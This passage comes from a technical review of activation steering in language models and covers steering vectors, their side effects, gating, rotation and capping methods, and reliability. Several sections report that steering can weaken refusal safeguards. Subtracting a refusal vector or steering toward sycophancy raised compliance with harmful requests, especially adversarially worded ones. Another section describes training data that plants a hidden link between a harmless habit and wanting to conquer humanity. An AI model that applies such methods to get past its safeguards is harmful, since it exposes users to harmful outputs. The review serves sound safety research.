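Shih and colleagues found a 16-dimensional subspace that captures how activations differ between the two hidden values. At layer 12, they added the part of the average difference that lies in this subspace, without rescaling it. The next hidden value then matched the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or perpendicular to the one they had found, it matched only about 2% of the time, so the model almost always continued from the written state.

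The move-swap test kept the edited state the same and changed the next move. The model's answers fitted the move it was given more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. Steering that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would not produce this gap. Another test pasted in an activation from a real occurrence of the other state, where the following step had led to the opposite hidden value. The model could have copied that step, but it followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8.

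The edit needs far fewer than 16 dimensions. Its effect levelled off at rank one in Q8 and rank two in D8, although the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. A single direction can therefore hold a value that the model uses in its computation, and a linear edit can change that value.

This depended on training with the intermediate states. A model fine-tuned on only the same moves and final states stayed at chance in the first test. The results were similar in Mistral-7B trained with intermediate states, where agreement with the edited state was 0.93 and 0.94. The edit also worked, though less strongly in Q8, when the model wrote its own list of states instead of continuing a correct one. The final answer then followed the edit in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8.

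### Ordinary steering vectors at natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task such as translation. They built each vector by finding the attention heads that contribute most to the task and averaging those heads' outputs over prompts that demonstrate the task.

On the Q8 task, function vectors produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the state edit. But the two interventions changed the model's activations quite differently. The function vector was about twice as large as the state edit, their cosine similarity was 0.25, and only 6–13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. This doesn't prove that the function vector worked differently, because later layers might still have converted it into the same change of state.

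The main test used two ordinary tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. The examples had the right answers in "correct" prompts, while "shuffled" prompts paired the same answers with the wrong words. The experimenters steered the model on shuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

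As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. This made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts, and they gave its average effect a score of 1:

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
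| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The natural change is the difference between the correct-prompt and shuffled-prompt activations at the steered layer. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At full size they produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they had almost no effect when shrunk to natural size. Copying over the correct-prompt activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. The vectors therefore did not work by recreating the model's correct-prompt activation at that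 layer.

The last four rows used vectors of the same length as the full-size function vector. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task helped, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, the function vector for another task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense. A random direction had a weaker effect, so direction mattered in Qwen too, but the effect wasn't specific to the task.

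Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. The effect on the task disappeared unless they waited until layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen or 18–25 of 32 in Llama to subtract it, so the layers in between had not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. In a second experiment, they had the model answer with one of two arbitrary labels and swapped what the labels stood for. The unsteered models mostly followed the swap, but the vector's effect did not reverse with it, so the vector doesn't simply represent "the correct answer".

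### How far the result extends

These experiments cover one task and one layer in each of two models, and the experimenters chose those tasks and layers because steering worked well there. The difference between Llama and Qwen could come from the tasks or layers as easily as from the models. The vectors were all function vectors, whereas most of the behaviours in this report are steered with mean differences between whole activations.

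The choice of layer may also explain part of the result. The experimenters took the function vectors from attention heads in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors. When the model processes the correct prompt, those heads have not yet run at the steered layer, so the activation there cannot contain their output. Copying that activation would then do little, even if the model later represents the task in much the same form as the function vector. This would also explain why subtracting the vector partway through the model removed its effect. It does not explain the vectors' size, since the experimenters multiplied the heads' average output by 15 in Qwen and by 10 in Llama.

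Other vectors do work at their natural size. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in three models using the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, at a strength of 1. Adding this vector made the models refuse 97–100% of harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with 80–85% of harmful ones. Although the vector was its natural size, its placement was not natural, because the experimenters applied the same shift to every token. But the misalignment vector that Cao and colleagues took from a fine-tuned model did almost nothing at its natural size and worked only at two to three times that size.

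Task vectors also do not usually work by favouring particular answers. Nadaf (2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*) made mean-difference vectors for 12 tasks in six models and examined them with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier activation to see which words it favours. Even vectors with success rates above 90% favoured an incoherent mixture of words. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens did not find the right answer at any layer of the unsteered model.

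The logit lens can miss information, and a small nonlinear network found the answer in five of those ten cases. But Nadaf also found a difference between model families that is hard to explain by the lens's limitations alone. Steering often made the right answer readable in Mistral's intermediate layers but hardly changed what was readable in those of Llama and Gemma, although it succeeded just as often in those models. The same method may therefore work through different mechanisms in different models.

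### Does it matter if the route is unnatural?

In one sense, every steered activation is unnatural. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about training, there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activation as a steered run. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost surely misses them all. The theorem would hold even for a vector a millionth of the natural size, so it is little help in judging whether a particular vector reproduces the model's own computation.

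The distance from the activation to those points is more informative. Mishra and colleagues searched the vocabularies of three small models, token by token, for a prompt that would reproduce the steered activations. The same search recovered the exact prompt from unsteered activations, but every candidate prompt produced activations far from the steered ones. The nearest candidate was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

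Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions, including ones based on mean differences, often move activations away from their natural distribution. They call this shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it triggers pathways that ordinary inputs never activate.

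In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately created the pernicious case by giving four language models extra pathways designed to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then used an optimiser to search for directions that would switch the model's next word between "he" and "she". Except when they disguised the pathways by keeping every neuron within its normal range, 81–100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the added pathways. These edits were often closer to natural activations than those that used the model's own mechanism. A vector's size or distance is therefore a poor guide to whether it works through the wrong mechanism. This also applies to the factors of 77 and 26.

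Liu and Chen also looked for such cases in the unmodified models. They added mean differences at up to five times their natural size, and at most 0.2% of the successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring about mean differences, at least on simple grammatical tasks. However, among edits that used planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of those with out-of-range neurons but less than 3% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

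A control method need not imitate the model if the goal is only to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. Liu and Chen accept this for the claim that a direction is sufficient to control a behaviour, and Grant and colleagues likewise say that the harm from not imitating the model depends on what one is claiming. But if an edit changes a state and we know how the model uses that state, we can predict the edit's effect in situations that nobody has tested, as Shih and colleagues did when they swapped the move. With a vector that merely produces the right output, we have to measure the effect on each new kind of input.

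### Why several vectors can produce one behaviour

Earlier sections gave examples of dissimilar vectors from different training runs, and of several directions that control refusal about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put the earlier explanation, that part of each vector may have no effect, in general terms. For a small steering strength α, the model's output scores o change approximately in proportion to the vector:

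o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The matrix J records how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. If moving the activation along a direction n doesn't affect the output scores, then Jn = 0 and J(v + n) = Jv. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors work equally well.

The argument requires a single direction that has no effect on the output for any input, because J differs between inputs. Such a direction may not exist, since a language model has many more output scores than activation entries, but a direction with a very small effect may be enough in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared mean differences with principal components for five traits in two models. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under them differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This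 is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that barely steer at all would also have similar effects.

The refusal vectors studied by Cheng and colleagues give better evidence, because they clearly work. They compared the mean-difference vector with two vectors trained in different ways, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they identified the connections between model components that carried its effect. About a tenth of the connections accounted for 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%. The set found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large carried less than 10%.

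All three vectors therefore seem to rely on the same mechanism. Most of their effect through attention came from changing what information the attention heads passed on, and hardly any from changing which tokens the heads attended to. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero without losing much of its effect, and the remaining entries overlapped between the three vectors more than expected by chance. They tested only refusal, at one layer per model.

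Much larger families of vectors exist. Nadaf cites an experiment by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour. If they all worked through a single useful direction, they would have to be oversized. Suppose n perpendicular vectors of length a all have the same component c along that direction. The squares of their components cannot add up to more than a², so

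nc² ≤ a²

If the vectors share a useful direction, then with n = 800, c is at most a/28, so each vector is at least 28 times as long as its component along that direction. Alternatively, the vectors may not share a useful direction at the steered layer, and later, nonlinear layers may turn quite different inputs into similar outputs.

Vectors from different layers can converge on similar effects. Sinii and colleagues also compared the shifts that their single-layer reasoning vectors caused at the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For vectors from any two layers except the last, the average shifts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, even though the directions were nearly perpendicular at the layers in between. But their results with perpendicular vectors at the same layer were weaker, which shows that not every vector is easy to replace.

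A vector that controls a behaviour is "a direction" for it, but calling it "the direction" requires further evidence. To locate the mechanism, it is better to find what all the effective vectors share than to inspect any one of them. Showing that the model uses this shared part as a state in its computation is harder, because it requires a rule that predicts what should happen when the state changes. Shih and colleagues had such a rule for their moves, but nobody has written one for refusal or flattery.

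## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others, including some that standard tests don't cover. In several experiments, steered models kept their knowledge and fluency but became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts. Steering has these side effects partly because a steering vector usually has a component along the directions for other behaviours. Removing that component helps less than one might expect, so researchers have also tried to control when and how far they push the activations.

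### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which steering changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. Nobody can check everything else, so Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question into three parts:

- General specificity: the model keeps unrelated abilities, such as fluency, general knowledge and arithmetic.
- Control specificity: the model keeps closely related behaviours on ordinary inputs.
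- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example when someone words a prompt to deceive it.

Goyal and Daumé's main experiment concerned over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to make the models answer such requests while still refusing harmful ones. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included some among the examples that the steering vector should favour. They also chose the steering strength that best separated the two kinds of request on validation data.

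The table gives the results for the mean difference, before and after steering. Compliance is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. Safety is 100 minus a harmfulness score from a separate classifier.

| Model | Compliance | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
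| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering reduced over-refusal and mostly preserved safety on plainly worded harmful requests. General abilities fell significantly in only one combination of method and model, where a vector trained by gradient descent cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62% to 33%. But resistance to adversarial wording fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. (The paper's text gives the fall in Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%, but these figures are relative to the starting score of 55.) Leaving refusals of harmful requests out of the training examples made little difference, so including them had given little protection.

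A model can pass the ordinary safety test and fail the adversarial one because harmful requests differ in how close they are to being answered. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0. An ordinary harmful request scores 5 and a disguised one scores 1. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the ordinary request, which now scores 3, but answers the disguised one, which now scores −1. Goyal and Daumé found some evidence for this in Qwen. When they plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, though the plot shows only two of the thousands of dimensions.

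They found the same pattern in an experiment unrelated to refusal. They steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what the models remembered. Steering with the mean difference raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on such questions from 35% to 52% and hardly changed its accuracy without any text (49% to 48%). But when the text was on a related topic and didn't answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. For example, a model asked who won a basketball championship in 1994 might get a text about the 1996 winner. Steering had made models rely more on the text they were given, whether or not it was relevant.

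### What a claim of specificity needs

Goyal and Daumé compared steered models with unsteered ones. This comparison can show that steering has a side effect, but not that a particular direction causes it, since any large disturbance might weaken a model's defences. Showing that a vector has a specific effect requires four further controls.

The most common control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If it has the same effect, the direction doesn't matter. But this control is easy to pass, because in a space of d dimensions the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for 3,584 dimensions. A random vector of length 60 therefore moves an activation by only about 1 along any direction the model uses.

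Vectors for other concepts are a harder test than random vectors, because later layers respond to their directions. The past-tense vector in the previous section easily beat a random vector but not a vector for an unrelated task, so it would have looked specific if the random vector had been the only control.

The experimenter also needs inputs where the behaviour is irrelevant and steering should hardly change the output. Coherence scores help avoid counting broken text as a success. It helps to score instruction-following separately, as AxBench does, because a fluent reply may not answer the question.

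In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT to explain things by analogy, using all of these controls except vectors for other concepts. Xu subtracted the average activation for prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically" from the average for prompts that asked for an analogy, then added the difference while the model answered neutral prompts. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy, its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The harmonic mean of the three scores rose from 3.22 to 3.94 with steering, but stayed at about 3.22 with random vectors of equal length.

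Xu then applied the vector to creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies. The replies contained more analogies, grew from 49 to 57 tokens on average, and scored 4.28 for fluency. Xu takes this as evidence that the vector doesn't merely simplify the text. The result is less encouraging about specificity, because the vector added analogies that the prompts hadn't asked for. Subtracting the vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41.

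Without the missing control, we can't tell whether a vector for vivid writing or simple language would also have raised the analogy mark. The judge's other marks are a little suspicious too. With the analogy vector, fluency rose from 3.96 to 4.31 and instruction-following from 3.93 to 4.23. It isn't obvious why analogies should improve either, so a good analogy may have influenced all three marks. But human ratings also support the main effect. Fifteen people rated analogies from three models without knowing which replies came from steering. Their ratings averaged 1.32 without steering, 3.16 with it and 3.80 when the prompt asked for an analogy.

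### Side effects on refusal

Steering with a vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made mean-difference vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by adding and subtracting these vectors, and measured how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests, with and without adversarial wording.

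Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the compliance rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50 (the paper writes these changes as percentages). The rate typically changed by less than 15 points for plainly worded requests and often by more than 30 for adversarial ones, which again suggests that steering affects compliance most for requests near the border between refusal and compliance.

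As one might expect, vectors for sycophancy and openness made most models more compliant. Other effects were less intuitive. For example, the vector for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made models safer by this measure. Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect. Vectors that made models refuse more harmful requests could also make them refuse more harmless ones, so a lower compliance rate was not always an improvement.

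Tests of general ability would not have revealed most of these changes. Steering usually changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5 points, although it changed one 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by as much as 12.

### Why removing the overlap is not enough

The dot product gives the simplest explanation for these side effects. Let u be a unit vector along the direction for a second behaviour. Adding αv changes an activation's projection onto u by

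α(v·u)

If the steering vector v has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a unit vector u, then v·u = 2, so each unit of steering strength moves the activation by 2 along u. If v and u are perpendicular, steering doesn't move the activation along u.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues compared each trait vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on compliance. With one type of adversarial wording, similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect between traits in five of the six models. In the smallest model, similarity and effect were related only under the other two conditions. Each comparison used only nine vectors.

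If overlap with the refusal direction causes the side effect, removing that overlap should reduce the effect. Ablating the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding the vector to the activations reduced the average side effect by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

The overlap predicts the side effect well but accounts for little of it, which can happen if refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose that later layers respond equally to the first two coordinates of the activation, but the experimenter has found only the first. The table gives two steering vectors, each of length 9.

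| Steering vector | Component along the known direction | Total effect on refusal | Effect after removing the known component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4, 8) | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| (1, 4, 8) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The known component predicts the effect perfectly because it rises and falls with the unknown one, but removing the known component cuts the effect by only 20%. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation, which fits the earlier finding that several independent directions control refusal. They also point out that later layers may put back a refusal component that the vector no longer contains.

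Goyal and Daumé tested another form of removal as one of their five methods. It takes the direction for over-refusal, removes part of its overlap with the direction for genuine refusal, and ablates what remains. Resistance to adversarial wording fell by 9 to 25 points with this method, compared with 15 to 28 for the mean difference. The fall was smaller in all four models, but by no more than 6 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the overlap, because this method ablates a direction while the mean-difference method adds one.

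Two behaviours can also occur together even when their vectors don't overlap. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Behavioral Couplings* by deliberately linking pairs of habits. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two habits. One character, for example, was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. After training, the model showed neither habit when questioned.

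They then steered the model towards one of the two habits, using a vector made like the persona vectors described earlier. The other habit appeared too. In a second test, they removed the vector's component along the other habit's direction before steering. The table gives the highest rates they found across layers and steering strengths.

| Steered towards | Habit that also appeared | Original vector | Overlap removed |
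|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap made almost no difference. These are the best results from a search, apparently with only ten test questions per habit, so a gap of 10 points means little. The second habit appeared only at some layers and strengths, but steering a model that had not read the documents never produced it. The link must therefore come from what the model learned from the documents. The vector probably makes the whole character more active, as in the persona explanation of emergent misalignment.

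Editing the steering vector cannot easily prevent this kind of side effect. It also occurs without steering. When Hahm and colleagues told the model to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of replies. An experimenter who doesn't know that the two habits are linked has no reason to test for the second.

### Steering only where it is needed

Another remedy leaves the vector as it is but applies it only to some inputs or tokens. If a model is already polite, there is no need to push it away from toxic language. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) multiply the steering strength by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed separately for each token and layer. For additive steering, their rule amounts to

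h′ = h + g(h)αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

The vector w and the number c come from a classifier trained to tell unwanted text from neutral text. If the classifier gives an activation a 95% probability of belonging to unwanted text, the model gets 95% of the full steering, and at 5% it gets almost none.

They tested the gate on toxic language in three models, comparing it with three other methods that adapt to the input. CAST switches steering on when an activation is similar enough to a reference direction. MERA scales the push with the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a matrix that converts each activation into a push. The table gives the toxicity of the replies, in percent. For each method, it uses the strength that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. (Perplexity measures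 how badly a model predicts a text.)

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

With the gate, the experimenters could steer harder before a model's general abilities suffered. In one demonstration, they steered a model away from mentioning bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. The model began to write about programming under ordinary steering, but with the gate it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

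Gating requires only 32 extra neutral sentences to train the classifier and about 2d extra arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, where d is the number of entries in the activation. The classifier is the weak point, because if it learns nothing, it outputs about 0.5 for every input, which amounts to ordinary steering at half strength. Perplexity and MMLU measure only general specificity, and the comparison didn't include adversarial prompts. If disguised harmful requests resemble harmless ones, as they did in Goyal and Daumé's plot, a gate meant to detect harmful requests could fail to turn steering on for them.

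Other rules use the activation's existing position along the steering direction and need no separate classifier. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), spherical steering, which You and colleagues introduced in 2026, turns an activation towards the wanted behaviour only if it clearly leans towards the opposite one. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets each token's target in proportion to how far its activation already lies along the direction, positively or negatively. Both rules leave unrelated tokens almost untouched, but they also do little where the activation contains no trace of the behaviour, which is often where an experimenter needs to steer to introduce it.

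### Preserving the activation's length

Adding a vector can disturb unrelated features even if it is perpendicular to all of them. Suppose an activation has length 100 and we add a perpendicular vector of the same length. The sum has length √(100² + 100²), or about 141. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, so every original feature shrinks to about 71% of the size it would have had without steering.

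Some methods therefore restore the original length after steering, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that spherical steering is equivalent to adding a suitable multiple of the vector and then shrinking the result to its old length. The next layer rescales its input anyway, so the rescaled input is the same with or without the shrinking. If restoring the length helps, it does so later, by preventing a longer activation from making everything that later layers add to the residual stream relatively smaller.

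In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) limit the disturbance more strictly by rotating the activation within a plane that contains the steering direction. This leaves everything perpendicular to the plane unchanged. For example, the activation (3, 4, 12) has length 13. If the first two coordinates form the plane, the part in the plane is (3, 4), which has length 5. Rotating that part to point along the first coordinate changes the activation to (5, 0, 12), which still has length 13 and the same third coordinate. Unlike addition, rotation cannot raise the first coordinate above 5.

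In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) report that Angular Steering often makes small models incoherent, and they attribute this to a formula that doesn't preserve the length of activations. The formula they quote does preserve length, but it loses differences between activations because it turns them all to the same angle. For example, it sends both (3, 4, 12) and (−3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and all three have length 13.

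Dang and Ngo's method instead turns every activation by the same angle. A quarter turn sends these two points to (−4, 3, 12) and (−4, −3, 12), so they stay distinct. The method steers only at layers where the average projections with and without the behaviour have opposite signs. They tested it on refusal in eight chat models, at 36 angles around the full circle. Perplexity never passed their limit for incoherent text, but it often did with both versions of Angular Steering, especially in the smaller models. Accuracy on short versions of five standard benchmarks stayed close to that of the unsteered models. This comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from keeping activations distinct, from the choice of layers, or from both.

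### Capping the activation

Capping sets a limit on an activation's component along a direction and acts only when the activation crosses it. Lu and colleagues introduced it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to stop chat models from slipping out of their usual character. The direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, separates a model's default helpful manner from the other characters it can play. Anthropic, which supported the research, suggests monitoring activity along this axis to detect when a model begins to drift. For a unit vector v and a floor τ, the rule is

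h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

The table compares it with addition and ablation for activations with three different projections onto v.

| Projection before | After adding 4v | After ablation | With a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 0 | 7 |

Capping changes activations more the further their projections are beyond the limit, and leaves those within the limit unchanged. Like ablation, it removes differences between the activations it changes, since they all end up with the same projection.

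The effect of capping depends on where the floor is set. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 sampled replies, in which models acted as the default Assistant or as other characters. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), this value gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is also close to the average for the default Assistant's own replies. Many normal replies must therefore fall below the floor, and capping will change them too, though usually by less than it changes a reply that has drifted far.

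Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. In Qwen3-32B, the best range was layers 46 to 53. The floor also needs recalibrating for other kinds of input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that floors set on English text do not carry over to other languages, because the model's default state is at a different point on the axis. If the default is lower than in English, the cap alters even ordinary replies. If it is higher, the model can drift further before the cap takes effect.

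## How reliable is steering on familiar inputs?

A steering vector's effect is fairly predictable on average, but not on a single input. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, vectors for 36 behaviours pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, even though these had the same format and source as the questions used to build the vectors. This proportion varies greatly between behaviours. Researchers can partly predict it by checking how consistently a behaviour shifts the activations across the contrast pairs used to build its vector.

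### Measuring the effect on one input

Tan and colleagues measure the effect of steering with the logit difference introduced in the first section:

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

If the model can only choose between the two answers, the one that shows the behaviour has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−m), so both are equally likely when m = 0. Tan and colleagues compute m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to these values by least squares. Its slope is the steerability. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and the input is anti-steerable.

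The table gives the scores of two invented inputs at three strengths.

| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Input B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is the sum of each strength times its score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths. This gives (1 + 0 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 for A and (−1 + 0 + 0) / 2 = −0.5 for B. The average slope is 0.5, so reporting only the average would make the vector look successful, even though adding it on input B lowers the probability of the behaviour from 62% to 50%.

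A fitted line can hide failures too. Scores of 0, 2 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 have a slope of 0.5, although adding the vector lowers the score from 2 to 1. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, instead call an input anti-steerable if its score is lower at strength 1 than without steering. Under either definition, the model may give the same answer to an anti-steerable input as it would without steering. For example, a fall in score from 5 to 4 only lowers the probability of that answer from 99.3% to 98.2%.

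### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For every behaviour in their 40 datasets, steerability varied widely between inputs, and some inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their steerability was negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The spread also differed between datasets. On one about accepting a new, neutral goal, steerability was close to a high median for most inputs, while on one about preferring small early rewards to larger later ones, it fell into two separate clusters.

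Part of the variation came from a bias towards one answer letter, which remained even with balanced data. The favoured letter differed between datasets. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", the models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes".

Balancing removes the letter from the vector, but it can't make the later layers respond equally to the vector under both letters. Suppose the steerability is 2 when the behaviour is under B and −0.5 when it is under A. The average over a balanced dataset is then 0.75, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help either, because it shifts the score by the same amount at every strength and leaves the slope unchanged. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so there may be further biases that nobody has identified.

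Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the poor results. Widening or narrowing the range of steering strengths also made little difference. The behaviour mattered more than the model, since datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77).

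Braun and colleagues found the rate of one-third in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it. The rate ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues for a rate of 30–50%, which fits the less steerable behaviours but not the most steerable ones. It also reports a more complete failure, in which the mean difference steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of its four tasks.

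More data would probably not have helped. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99, so the choice of sample hardly affected them. Changing the prompts did not help much either. They tried seven kinds of contrast pair, which varied in whether the prompt already contained an answer, an instruction to show the behaviour, or five demonstrations. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, although their vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with each other.

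Newer models and stronger steering can give much better results. On questions about early rewards, Hundia and colleagues raised the share of short-sighted answers from 24% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B and from 34% to 92% in Qwen3.5-9B. They chose the layer and a strength of up to 10 separately for each behaviour. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the share of sycophantic answers only from 86% to 88%. These figures count final answers, so they don't show how many inputs shifted the wrong way without changing the answer.

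### Averages are more reliable than single effects

Average effects carry over well to new questions of the same kind. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and strength using validation questions, then kept them fixed for the test questions. Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Settings that worked well on one set also worked well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from the same example pairs with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

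This can be true even when a large share of inputs are anti-steerable. If the effect on single inputs has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 300 questions has a standard error of 0.3 / √300, or about 0.017. Two sets of that size will then give nearly the same average, even though the effect varies widely between questions. A developer can rely on such an average when the goal is fewer flattering replies overall, but not when every reply must be safe.

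A method that works in a few models may not work in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods were function vectors, the related task vectors, and DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers. The original studies had used only a handful of models. In the larger test, many models did not improve and some got worse. None of the three methods uses the mean difference for a trained behaviour, so the study is better evidence that testing few models is risky than it is about the vectors in this section.

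### Why some behaviours steer reliably

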